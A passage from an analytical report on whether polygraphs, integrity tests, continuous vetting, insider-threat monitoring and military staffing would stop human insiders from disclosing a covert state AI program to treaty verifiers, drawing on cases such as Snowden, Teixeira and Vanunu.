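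According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department's polygraph program shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

The main obstacle, even in newer studies, is that researchers rarely know which examinees in a real screening program are lying. Asonov and colleagues (2023), in *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, describe banks that use polygraphs to screen job candidates and staff in sensitive roles, with questions about drugs, bribery and disclosure of confidential information. They argue that a second, unbiased examiner can detect the first one's errors by reviewing the session. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* (2024) replies that such a review can only show that two examiners disagree, because the second examiner is also giving an opinion.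 The objection seems right, since a tool trained to match expert reviewers could become very consistent without becoming better at finding liars.

The results look much better when researchers know who is guilty. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026), an examiner using a polygraph correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones, after 5 of 39 examinations were excluded. At that accuracy, testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, would catch about nine spies and flag about 1,175 innocent people. But the examiner was testing whether participants recognised details of a particular crime, and someone who will disclose in five years has no such details to recognise yet.

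A verifier could make better use of the polygraph than a covert AI program's security officers could. Scher lists lie detection as one of eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects, and suggests using it in interviews with AI researchers and with officials likely to know about such projects. A verifier could ask a researcher whether he had worked on a secret project since the treaty took effect. That question concerns his own past and has a fairly clear answer. Scher accepts that the polygraph's reliability for screening is not established, but thinks that even weak signals could prompt further investigation.

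### Integrity tests

A 1988 law bars most private employers in the United States from using polygraphs in hiring. Many use integrity tests instead. These are questionnaires about a candidate's attitude to theft and rule-breaking, past misconduct, or traits such as conscientiousness. Unlike polygraphs, they are designed to predict behaviour, and researchers have compared scores with what employees later did.

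*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth, Raymark and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.32 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between test scores and counterproductive behaviour at work, which includes theft and unexcused absence. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Someone willing to admit bad behaviour on one questionnaire is probably willing to admit it on another, so the lower figure may be the better guide to what an employer would see.

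Neither figure measures disclosure of state secrets, which is far too rare to appear in such studies. Theft and absence may not be good substitutes for it, because someone who takes evidence of an illegal program to a legislator may never have falsified an expense claim.

### What a filter does to the disclosure rate

A test that is hopeless at identifying individuals can still change the make-up of a workforce. Suppose N people apply for secret work and a fraction p of them would disclose if hired. The filter rejects a share s of these would-be disclosers, leaving pN(1 − s). It rejects a share q of all applicants, leaving N(1 − q) people in total. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction of would-be disclosers among those who pass. If they disclose as often as they would have done without the filter, then

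new rate = old rate × (1 − s)/(1 − q)

As in the earlier example of an agency that rejects 9.2 percent of applicants, the rate falls only if s is larger than q.

In the committee's polygraph example, the sensitive setting rejects 80 percent of the spies and 16.06 percent of everyone tested. This lowers the share of spies among those who pass by 76 percent (0.20 ÷ 0.8394 ≈ 0.24), compared with 20 percent at the lenient setting. The Energy Department could not sensibly discard 1,598 loyal employees to catch eight spies, but an employer with plenty of applicants might not care how many innocent people it turned away. False positives are therefore a much weaker argument against vetting recruits for a covert program than against vetting a laboratory's existing staff, at least if suitable recruits are easy to find.

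How well screening works depends on how closely its scores correlate with the disposition to disclose. Nobody has measured that correlation, so the results below are only illustrations from a simple model. The model assumes that the disposition and the screening score each follow a bell curve among applicants, with some correlation between them. The 0.1 percent of applicants most disposed to disclose would do so, and the state rejects the 1 or 10 percent with the worst scores.

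| Correlation | Would-be disclosers removed by rejecting 1% | Change in rate | Would-be disclosers removed by rejecting 10% | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.4% | +0.6% | 5% | +5% |
| 0 | 1% | none | 10% | none |
| 0.15 | 3% | −2% | 22% | −13% |
| 0.3 | 8.5% | −7.5% | 39% | −32% |
| 0.5 | 23% | −22% | 68% | −64% |

Rejecting a tenth of applicants lowers the disclosure rate by about a third if the correlation is 0.3, roughly the overall figure for integrity tests and ordinary misconduct. If the correlation is 0.15, the figure from employers' records, the rate falls by 13 percent. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the rate by almost two thirds, but in this model it corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.90, which the committee thought too high for real polygraph screening. That accuracy would be remarkable for a test that has to predict what a candidate will do.

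The size of the rejected group matters nearly as much. At the refusal rates of about 5 to 9 percent reported by several American intelligence agencies, a correlation of 0.3 would lower the disclosure rate by 21 to 30 percent. In ordinary defence work, where formal refusals are well below 1 percent, the same correlation would lower it by less than 7.5 percent. Counting people who drop out or never apply would raise the share screened out in both settings, and could make the reduction in disclosures larger or smaller.

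### Honest candidates and conscience

A correlation of 0.3 between screening results and later disclosure may be reasonable for people who sell secrets, because debt, deceit and resentment can leave traces that investigators look for. There is less reason to expect it for people who disclose because they think a program is wrong.

Research on spies helps little here because most of it concerns other motives. Wilder restricts her article to spies who act mainly out of self-interest. She attributes their conduct to a combination of personality problems, a personal crisis and an opportunity, but notes that a few people regard spying as a moral duty. In a companion article from the CIA, she ranks leaking beside espionage as a major threat and finds personality weaknesses as important in today's spies as in earlier ones. If such weaknesses were also important in whistleblowers, ordinary psychological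 screening would catch some of them. But an agency's psychologist may be inclined to see a disorder in people who have damaged the agency, even when others would say they acted on principle.

Motives also change over time. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 people who committed espionage-related offences, and counts some leakers among them. Money was a motive for 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s but only 28 percent of the 67 who began from 1990 onwards. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22 percent of the later group. Money has become a less common motive, so credit checks are probably less useful than they once were, even against spies.

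The correlation between screening results and later disclosure could be close to zero when the disclosure is driven by conscience. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined results from 26 samples and found that personal characteristics were more closely related to people's stated intention to report wrongdoing than to whether they had actually reported it. Many people say they would speak up, but whether they do seems to depend a good deal on the circumstances. Most of this research concerns ordinary workplaces, where reporting wrongdoing is seldom a crime, so it may not apply well to secret programs.

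Vetting could also make disclosure more likely, if the honesty and respect for the law that adjudicators favour make people more likely to object to a secret breach of a treaty. It may reject an applicant who lies easily, even though that person would have been comfortable working in the program.

But honest people also keep promises, including promises of secrecy. Someone who follows rules because they are rules may accept a superior's assurance that the program is lawful and think it improper to judge for himself. So vetting probably selects both for integrity, which might encourage disclosure in a forbidden program, and for obedience, which would discourage it. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger among people with clearances. For insiders whose only reason to speak is conscience, it seems reasonable to guess that the correlation between favorable vetting results and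 disclosure is close to zero, and it could be positive or negative.

Suppose that half of the potential disclosers among applicants would act for money and half from conscience, and that the state rejects 10 percent of all applicants. If screening removes 39 percent of the first group but only 5 percent of the second, the rate of potential disclosers among those hired falls by about 13 percent. The share of them who would act from conscience rises from 50 to about 61 percent. A verifier might welcome that change, since informants who aren't selling information may be more believable.

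### When the intention forms

Screening before hiring works best against people who already intend to disclose, but evidence from American spies suggests that few of them had that intention when they were hired. *Espionage*, an article Fischer wrote for the Defense Department's security staff, describes Project Slammer, a government study in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed imprisoned spies at length. None of the 30 spies interviewed by the time Fischer wrote had entered a position of trust intending to commit espionage. They turned to it after they were hired, sometimes years later and often during a crisis such as mounting debts or a bereavement, and they rarely thought of themselves as disloyal.

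Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, accepts that an organisation occasionally hires someone who is hiding a plan to spy, but thinks employees more often turn to espionage later, when their circumstances change.

The Slammer result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The 30 were prisoners who agreed to talk, and a prisoner has reason to present his crime as a lapse under pressure rather than a plan. Even in a random sample of 30 spies, finding none with a prior intention to spy would be compatible with a true share of nearly 10 percent. A more serious problem is that the study could include only people who had passed whatever vetting they faced. If investigators had been very good at spotting infiltrators, the prisons would also contain few of them.

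Some people are already working for a foreign intelligence service when they apply for secret work. Ana Montes agreed to work for Cuban intelligence before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she worked there for 16 years before the FBI arrested her. Glenn Duffie Shriver took money from Chinese intelligence officers and applied to the CIA on their behalf, but he failed to get in and pleaded guilty in 2010. Vetting therefore has some value against planted agents. A covert AI program would presumably want the same protection, since a rival state could try to place an agent in it.

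A planted agent is a different problem from an employee who changes his mind. If recruiters disguised the work, recruits could hardly have planned to expose it before they were hired, so screening could not have detected such a plan.

### Edward Snowden's background checks

In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about American surveillance. He said he did it because the surveillance was wrong and the public ought to know about it. His record is unusually well documented for someone who claims such a motive. The fullest official account of his vetting is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee is hostile to him, calling him a serial fabricator and denying that he was legally a whistleblower. Its staff did not interview him, and they learned what his NSA colleagues had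 said from officials who had read reports of the colleagues' interviews.

Snowden first obtained a Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a job as a security guard at a University of Maryland research centre. The investigation made one adverse finding, that a woman did not recommend him for access to classified information. A counsellor he saw recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph. By 2006 he was working for the CIA, where his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008.

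He then moved to an NSA contractor. NSA security staff checked a shared clearance database on 31 March 2009, found nothing adverse and approved him about a week later. An entry, redacted in the published version of the review, was soon added to his record, but the NSA did not learn of it at the time. When his employer tried to assign him to CIA systems in 2010, the CIA refused him access because of that entry. He kept his clearance and later went back to the NSA.

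Snowden's periodic reinvestigation, which the company U.S. Investigations Services completed in 2011, also found nothing adverse. Government Executive's *Snowden’s Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013) reports that an official review criticised the company for interviewing too few people. The House Intelligence Committee adds that the investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors, did not independently check a security violation he had reported himself, and obtained no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. In early 2012 he took another polygraph, which he passed on the second attempt after an inconclusive first. By the committee's account, he began downloading documents in bulk that July.

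Defenders of vetting can reasonably argue that this vetting was done badly. A competent investigator would have called the CIA and learned that the employee had ignored the chain of command and quarrelled with his managers. That might have ended his access in 2011, which would have prevented him from taking the NSA's documents.

But it would have ended his access because he was a difficult employee. Many computer administrators are difficult, but very few take documents to the press. The most relevant sign came from a colleague in his early years as an NSA contractor, who recalled him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. An investigator who interviewed that colleague might have heard about it, but lawful criticism of policy is not a ground for refusing clearance under the American guidelines. The committee found no record that he had raised ethical concerns with CIA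 oversight officials or managers.

Snowden's opinions in 2009 might have led a loyalty check to rate him as exceptionally safe. In 2013 the technology site Ars Technica published chat logs from January 2009 in which a user it identified as Snowden raged at officials who had leaked secrets to *The New York Times* and wrote that they should be shot.

Snowden already intended to disclose when he joined his last employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, in 2013. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he had taken the job to gain access to information about NSA hacking. But he already held a clearance, so he did not face the scrutiny of a new applicant. His case supports better investigations and faster sharing of records between agencies, but it is much weaker evidence that investigators could have identified his motive in 2005.

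### Visible dissenters

Vetting can help a state reject people whose objections are already public, without predicting who will later change their minds. A recruiter for a covert AI program could check whether a candidate had signed open letters about advanced AI, resigned from a company in protest, or given internal documents to a journalist. This takes a few minutes per candidate and doesn't require a polygraph.

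The benefit depends on what share of future disclosers have left such a trail. Suppose 2 percent of applicants have left one, and this group includes 20 percent of those who would later disclose. Rejecting the whole group lowers the disclosure rate among the remaining applicants by about 18 percent (0.80 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.82). If the group includes 60 percent of future disclosers, the rate falls by about 59 percent. This is close to the reduction from the imaginary test with a correlation of 0.5, but with only a fifth as many applicants rejected.

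This kind of search may work unusually well in AI, because AI researchers argue in public about whether their work could kill everyone. For the same reason, rejecting everyone who has expressed concern could exclude a large part of the profession. Many of the most committed objectors would never have accepted the job anyway, so the search helps only when it excludes people who would have.

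## What does continuous evaluation add after hiring?

Continuous evaluation covers the years after hiring, when an employee may fall into debt, get to know a foreign official or decide that his work is wrong. The American version, which is the best documented, monitors employees much more closely for debts and crimes than for changes in belief.

### From periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

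The US government used to reinvestigate cleared staff on a fixed schedule, typically every five or ten years depending on the post. This was expensive and could leave misconduct unnoticed for years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

*Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting* credits much of the momentum for vetting reform to the 2013 Washington Navy Yard shooting, in which 12 people died. The gunman, Aaron Alexis, was a contractor who had received a Secret clearance in 2008. Police arrested him in 2010 after he fired a gun through his ceiling, but his next reinvestigation was not due until about 2018.

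Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Agencies started enrolling national security staff in fiscal 2020 and finished by the end of 2022. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* points out that contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

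DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records, that can run at any time while a person is eligible for access. In 2022 Federal News Network reported that the agency was adding foreign travel and credit history. If a check finds something, the system produces an alert, and staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. If so, investigators gather facts and an adjudicator decides the case. The agency can work with the employee to resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. FedManager's *Continuous Vetting For All DOD Security Clearance Holders In New DCSA Program* describes a case in which an alert arrived the day after a court issued a warrant for attempted murder, and the clearance holder was detained and lost his clearance.

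DCSA counted about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025 (DCSA, 2025). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 reports that 78 percent of the people the government vets were enrolled. The other 22 percent hold less sensitive jobs, so the staff of a secret program would normally be enrolled.

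The Performance Accountability Council's report for the first quarter gives an average of 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrollees each quarter. For 4.18 million people, that would be about 47,000 alerts. That is consistent with Jones's estimate of roughly 50,000 for the same quarter, which she measured from an official bar chart that had no printed values.

Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. By Jones's measurements, they peaked near 125,000 in the next quarter and then fell by more than half. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* nevertheless shows the backlog of alerts awaiting further investigation rising from 9,000 to 27,000 during the third quarter of fiscal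 2026.

The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting are late. It expects to move national security staff to the full version in fiscal 2028. That move depends on a computer system that the Department of Defense had expected to complete in 2019. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the system's delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors have also complained about unresolved alerts holding up employees who are moving to new positions.

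The council's regular metrics do not include how many alerts end in suspension or revocation, the number that matters most for selection. The existing statistics also warrant caution, because GAO found that 86 percent of the continuous-vetting figures it examined were inaccurate or incomplete.

DCSA estimates that it now discovers problems three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. Much of this gain comes from no longer waiting for periodic reinvestigations. If misconduct happens at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the next reinvestigation is five years away on average, and backlogs added to the delay. The estimate shows that the government learns sooner about the kinds of behaviour it already looked for, but not that it now detects other kinds.

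### Removal, deterrence and detection

Continuous evaluation can reduce disclosure through selection, by removing people whose circumstances have changed. It can also reduce disclosure without selection, by deterring those who stay or catching a disclosure while it is happening.

Automated record checks mainly help remove people already in the program, and they probably don't help much. At 1.13 alerts per 100 people a quarter, a program with 200 employees would receive about nine alerts a year. If one in ten alerts led to dismissal (an invented figure), the program would lose about one person a year. Whether that person was more likely than his colleagues to disclose secrets depends on what triggered the alert.

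ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process* reports that partway through fiscal 2021, DCSA had received 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, roughly 6 percent of those with clearances. Most concerned criminal conduct or money. An earlier post on the blog reports many alerts under the allegiance guideline and none under foreign influence or foreign preference. The blogger found this odd because no case at the defence appeals office had involved allegiance in four years. Perhaps the terrorism database produced matches that reviewers later dismissed.

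The 2021 figures also bear on deterrence. About 8,000 of the alerts concerned matters that clearance holders should have reported themselves but had not. The duty to report and the likelihood of automated detection evidently failed to persuade many of them. However, continuous vetting was still new to most contractors, and deciding whether to admit to an arrest is different from deciding whether to call a journalist.

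### Insider-threat programs

Insider-threat programs, which track what employees do at work, are the type of monitoring most likely to stop a disclosure. In October 2011, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up these programs, after the soldier Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks.

A typical program combines records from security, personnel and computer departments. Software on classified networks can log which files a person opens, copies or prints, and on some systems it also records keystrokes and takes screenshots. Analysts compare this activity with the person's duties and usual habits. An engineer who downloads 3,000 files from another team's folder at midnight will probably attract attention. The program also trains staff to recognize warning signs in colleagues and instructs them to report those signs.

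Monitoring after hiring can work well against someone who wants documents as proof. In January 2026, federal prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor in Maryland with a Top Secret clearance, with unlawfully retaining classified information. The FBI's affidavit relied partly on workplace records showing that he took screenshots of a classified report and printed them.

Computer monitoring is much weaker against someone who discloses only what he remembers. An insider in a covert AI program might need to tell a verifier only that the program exists and where it is. The verifier could then look for the building or for unexplained power use. The insider learned both facts by doing his job, so the logs would contain nothing unusual.

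### The signs of an objector

Someone who comes to think his program is wrong usually has choices short of disclosure. He might complain to a superior or a lawyer, ask to work on something else, or resign. These actions leave different evidence from the problems security officers traditionally look for.

| Sign | Where it appears | What it usually suggests to security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts | Credit records | He might sell secrets |
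| Arrest | Police records | He may be unreliable |
| Unreported foreign travel | Travel records | A foreign service may be recruiting him |
| Complaint about the program | Legal or personnel files, if he puts it in writing | He is conscientious, or difficult |
| Request for a transfer | Personnel files | Nothing unusual |
| Resignation | Personnel files | Nothing unusual, and his access will end |
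| Reading or copying files he doesn't need | Computer logs | He may be preparing a disclosure |

Computers can search outside databases for debts and arrests, but a complaint exists only inside the organisation, often only in a manager's memory. Transfers and resignations are so common that treating each as a threat would overwhelm the security office with false alarms.

A complaint is more informative, but it does not always precede a disclosure. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, raised objections to surveillance programs with his superiors, inspectors general and congressional staff before he spoke to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter. The House Intelligence Committee found no record that Edward Snowden made similar complaints to oversight officials. Monitoring complainants would have given a security office years of warning about Drake but perhaps none about Snowden.

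A government can aim its monitoring at people who object. The Food and Drug Administration secretly installed surveillance software on the computers of several of its scientists, who had warned Congress and others that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The software captured their emails and drafts, and the monitoring became public in 2012. American law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful complaint, but a state secretly breaking a treaty would have little reason to give that protection to the staff involved.

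Watching employees who complain also harms the state. Once employees notice that objectors lose their access, the cautious ones stop objecting aloud. Managers then can't tell them from everyone else, and lose both their best warning sign and the chance to change an objector's mind.

### Jack Teixeira

The Teixeira case shows that monitoring can fail even when colleagues notice warning signs. Jack Teixeira was a young airman who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat platform Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He seems to have wanted to impress his friends and was not a whistleblower, but he gathered documents at work much as a whistleblower seeking proof would have.

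The Department of Defense had enrolled all its cleared personnel in continuous vetting by October 2021, so automated checks were presumably running on Teixeira throughout. Federal News Network reports that the checks covered only crime, terrorism and eligibility at that stage. Even the later checks on credit and travel would probably have missed Teixeira, whose offence was reading classified material he didn't need for his job and discussing it online.

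In September 2022 his superiors learned that he had taken notes on classified intelligence and told him to stop. In October they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into such material. He kept his access after both orders, and kept it in early 2023 when someone again saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job.

The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that people in Teixeira's chain of supervision knew of as many as four incidents that they should have reported. A few colleagues knew more and deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that proper reporting could have shortened the disclosures by several months. The unit had also encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered, which made it less clear what Teixeira needed to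 know. Night shifts had little supervision, and nobody monitored what people printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

These were human failures, and better software would have fixed only some of them. Supervisors who like a colleague or dread the paperwork may raise a concern privately instead of reporting it formally. A covert program with a small, close team could have the same problem. It could also have too many reports, since managers who expect prison if the program leaks might report every odd remark.

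Fear of detection seems to have changed Teixeira's method without stopping him. According to the FBI's affidavit, a member of his chat group said that Teixeira had begun taking documents home to photograph because he worried about being caught copying out text at work. The same affidavit shows that investigators used computer logs to trace him after the documents had become public. The logs already existed, but no one had acted on them before then.

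### Polygraphs and leak investigations since 2025

From early 2025, several American agencies used polygraphs to look for leakers among their existing staff. The Department of Homeland Security tested employees after news organisations learned of planned immigration raids. In March 2025 its secretary, Kristi Noem, announced that the department had identified two leakers, but it is unclear from her announcement whether polygraphs exposed them.

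The Pentagon opened a leak investigation the same month and said it might use polygraphs. In April it dismissed three senior advisers, who denied leaking anything. That October, *The Washington Post* reported on leaked drafts of a plan to impose nondisclosure agreements and random polygraph tests on more than 5,000 people at the department.

*The New York Times* reported in July 2025 that examiners had asked some senior FBI employees whether they had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel. This question about loyalty to the leadership might identify critics, but many people criticise their boss without ever revealing a secret.

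No agency appears to have published evidence that these measures reduced leaks. A fair test would need counts of leaks from before and after an agency adopted the measures, preferably compared with counts from a similar agency that did not use polygraphs. Such counts are hard to make because officials discover only some leaks, and an agency hunting for them will find more even if the true number falls. Counting news stories is no better, because reporters often protect a source by leaving out the detail that would show a leak had occurred.

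Evidence that polygraphs drove people out is also thin, although there is at least one clear case. Michael Feinberg, a senior FBI agent in Virginia, resigned in 2025 after his superior told him he faced demotion and a polygraph about his friendship with Peter Strzok, a former agent whom the President disliked. Feinberg soon published an essay explaining why he had left. He disclosed no secret program, but the threatened test led him to become a public critic. Buyouts, layoffs and political disputes pushed so many people out of the government in 2025 that the effect of polygraphs is hard to isolate.

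### Mordechai Vanunu and the dismissed insider

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona. While studying at a nearby university, he became active in left-wing and pro-Palestinian politics. Security officers noticed and warned him, but he kept his job and his access. In 1985 he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs. He left later that year during layoffs, and accounts differ on how much his politics contributed to his departure.

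He then travelled through Asia to Australia, where he joined a church in Sydney and talked about his former work. That led him to *The Sunday Times*, which published his account on 5 October 1986 and estimated that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Israeli agents had already lured him from London to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

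Security officers had correctly identified Vanunu as a risk, and for a relevant reason. Leaving Dimona ended his access but not his knowledge, and left him free to travel. He might have disclosed what he knew even if he had stayed, since he took the photographs while still an employee. But while he worked at Dimona, his employer could question him, search his bag and notice his absence, and it could do none of these once he was in Sydney.

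Unlike a rejected applicant, a dismissed employee already knows the secret. He may also leave with a new grievance, and his replacement has to learn the secret too. Dismissing employees can therefore improve the workforce while increasing the number of people who could expose the program.

In the earlier example, a program with 200 knowing insiders runs for five years at a rate of one disclosure per 1,000 person-years, so the expected number of disclosures is 1 if nobody leaves. If 20 people instead leave at the end of each year and the state replaces them, the former employees will have accumulated 200 person-years outside the program by the end of the fifth year. The expected number rises to 1.2 if they disclose at the same rate as those inside, and to 1.4 if they disclose at twice that rate. In the second case, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 75 percent, compared with about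 63 percent if nobody leaves.

Former employees may disclose less often than current ones. Their knowledge goes out of date, they have no access to fresh proof, and many would rather forget the job. The state can still prosecute them, and a harsh one can threaten their families or forbid them to travel. Whether dismissing an objector lowers or raises the risk of disclosure therefore depends heavily on what the state does with him next.

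Ordinary vetting systems pay little attention to what happens to people after they lose access. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* lists what an American contractor must do when an employee loses his clearance, including cutting off his access, debriefing him and changing the lock combinations he knew. These steps protect the files and the building. In 2014 GAO found that most parts of the defence and homeland security departments could not readily say what had become of employees whose clearances they had revoked. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA has more recently acknowledged trouble contacting some people with open alerts because they have changed employers or left trusted positions.

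A covert AI program would probably be more careful. It could keep new recruits on harmless work for a year and dismiss doubtful ones before telling them anything, which would preserve the benefit of selection. If an objector already knew the secret, it might be safer to keep him employed, move him to a dull job and watch him. That is practical for three or four people in a team of 200, but if 40 came to fear what they were building, the state would have to watch all 40 or let some of them go.

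## Are soldiers and state employees less likely to disclose?

To keep a covert AI program secret, a state could staff it with military officers and career officials instead of people hired from companies. It would already have years of records on them, and it could punish them in ways that no company can. There are good reasons to expect them to disclose less often, but some also feel a duty to something other than their superiors.

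### How state service could reduce disclosure

In a volunteer army, selection starts with the decision to join. People who despise the government or can't bear taking orders seldom sign up. But recruits have many motives. *Military carrier choice during the Covid-19 pandemic in Hungary* lists security, a good living and comradeship among the attractions of service there, and a recruiter can't tell from any of these whether someone would keep an unlawful secret.

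Superiors decide who advances, so an officer who reaches a sensitive post has usually spent ten years or more showing them that he can keep secrets and won't embarrass them. No investigator could learn as much about an outside applicant. Still, most of that record comes from lawful work, and the officer may never have received an order he thought was wrong.

People who don't fit tend to leave, sometimes because the service wants them to. *Why Military Whistleblowers Fear Reprisal*, by the advocacy group POGO, describes Gene McCarty, a master sergeant in the Mississippi Air National Guard who reported unsafe aircraft maintenance. The Guard denied him re-enlistment in 2006, after 33 years in the military. His claim of reprisal failed, but whatever the reason for the decision, it removed someone who had complained.

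Recruits who stay are trained to follow orders promptly and depend on their unit, and loyalty to the unit may do more than obedience to keep them quiet. Norton (2017), in *Factors in the Reporting of Unethical Conduct*, interviewed 17 people on active duty, five students at a military academy and three at a civilian university. Their main stated reasons for not reporting misconduct were loyalty to their peers and self-protection. They worried mostly about what their peers would think of them and rarely mentioned official retaliation. One academy student said that new arrivals learn from their first day to bond with their classmates and look after them, so reporting one feels like betrayal.

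Military law makes objecting riskier. A civilian engineer who dislikes his project can usually resign, but a soldier who walks away from his post commits a crime. American courts-martial may infer that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, so a soldier who refuses an order risks punishment if he has misjudged its legality. An order to train an AI model in a secret building would not look plainly criminal, even if the work broke a treaty.

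Soldiers who complain also have weaker legal protection than civilian whistleblowers, according to the *Military Whistleblowing Guide* (2026) from the Government Accountability Project, another advocacy group. The practical difference may be small. The office that handles most reprisal complaints by civilian federal employees ruled for the whistleblower in 334 of nearly 4,500 cases between 2002 and 2007, or 7.4 percent, according to Lincoln Daily News. That was only slightly better than the military record.

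The risk of losing a pension or housing also discourages state employees from disclosing secrets. An American soldier generally qualifies for a military pension only after 20 years, so a sergeant with 17 years of service has far more to lose from dismissal than a private with two. Soldiers who live on base with their families may also lose their homes. These penalties are weakest for young staff such as Jack Teixeira, who was a 21-year-old airman when the FBI arrested him for sharing classified documents on Discord.

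Living on a closed site makes it harder to meet a journalist or foreign official, and easier for colleagues to notice an absence. Scientists from the Soviet biological weapons program defected despite such restrictions. Isolation could also encourage disclosure, because people who can discuss their work only with each other may discover that they share doubts.

A verifier could counter some of these mechanisms more easily than others. An offer of asylum and an income could partly make up for a lost pension, but it would do little to weaken ten years of loyalty to a unit.

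### Do armies attract obedient people or make them?

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations come to consist of similar people through attraction, selection and attrition. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes a cycle in which organisations attract people who resemble their members, choose recruits who are also similar, and lose those who do not fit. If this is right, an army or a ministry would gradually become more uniform even if none of its members changed their views.

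An early test gave the idea weak support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, participants received job offers from two organisations and accepted the one they preferred. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. Later research better supports the claim that members of an organisation resemble one another, but these studies usually measure personality or values, not willingness to reveal a secret.

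Because disclosure is so rare, greater uniformity among state employees could reduce it considerably. In the bell-curve model used earlier for screening, the 0.1 percent of people most disposed to disclose would do so. If state service lowered everyone's disposition by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ, that share would halve to 0.05 percent. If it instead left the average unchanged but made people more alike, shrinking the standard deviation by a tenth, the share would fall by about 70 percent. No one has measured either change, and making people more alike in other respects, such as ambition, would not have this effect.

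Studies that follow people before and after service can separate selection from training. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2012) tracked young German men who could choose between military and civilian service. Those who went into the military were already less agreeable, less anxious and less open to new experience at school. After training they were less agreeable than the comparison group, and they still were five years later.

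The German result supports both selection and a lasting effect of training, but it does not clearly imply that soldiers are less likely to disclose secrets. People who are less open to new experience may be slower to question what they are told. But agreeable people avoid conflict, so a man who has become less agreeable might find it easier to defy his colleagues. The men in the study also served short terms, as conscripts or their civilian equivalents, and may not resemble officers who spend 20 years in a weapons laboratory.

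### Duties that could favour disclosure

Military training also teaches people that they must refuse unlawful orders. American service members swear to support the Constitution, and officers learn to see themselves as professionals with their own standards. An officer who believes his government is endangering the country could conclude that loyalty requires him to act against the government.

UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty US troops and found that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them (UMass Amherst, 2025). Just over 40 percent gave examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey, and 26 percent named harming civilians without being prompted (Asia Times, *When US troops refuse illegal commands*, 2025). Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, cautions that whether they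 would disobey is "a murkier question" (UMass Amherst, *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*).

Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports on a survey of more senior officers. It covered 221 officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, at three of the five American war colleges in 2020 and 2021. Just over 87 percent believed that a senior officer could sometimes disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order from civilians and still be loyal to a higher good. More than a third thought that officers had a compelling moral obligation to disobey and publicly resign in such cases.

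These officers were much more cautious about how they would act. About 66 percent would go over their immediate superior to a more senior official. About 35 percent would deliberately slow the work down, and roughly 15 percent would disobey and then resign publicly or wait for dismissal. About 53 percent preferred resigning quietly to other ways of resigning. Only 18.4 percent of the roughly 1,200 students invited took part, and officers with strong views on dissent were probably more likely to answer.

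Refusing an order is also different from disclosing it. A colonel who declines to join a covert AI program, or resigns from it without explanation, has followed his conscience but still kept the secret. A verifier gains nothing directly, though the colonel becomes one more former insider who might talk later.

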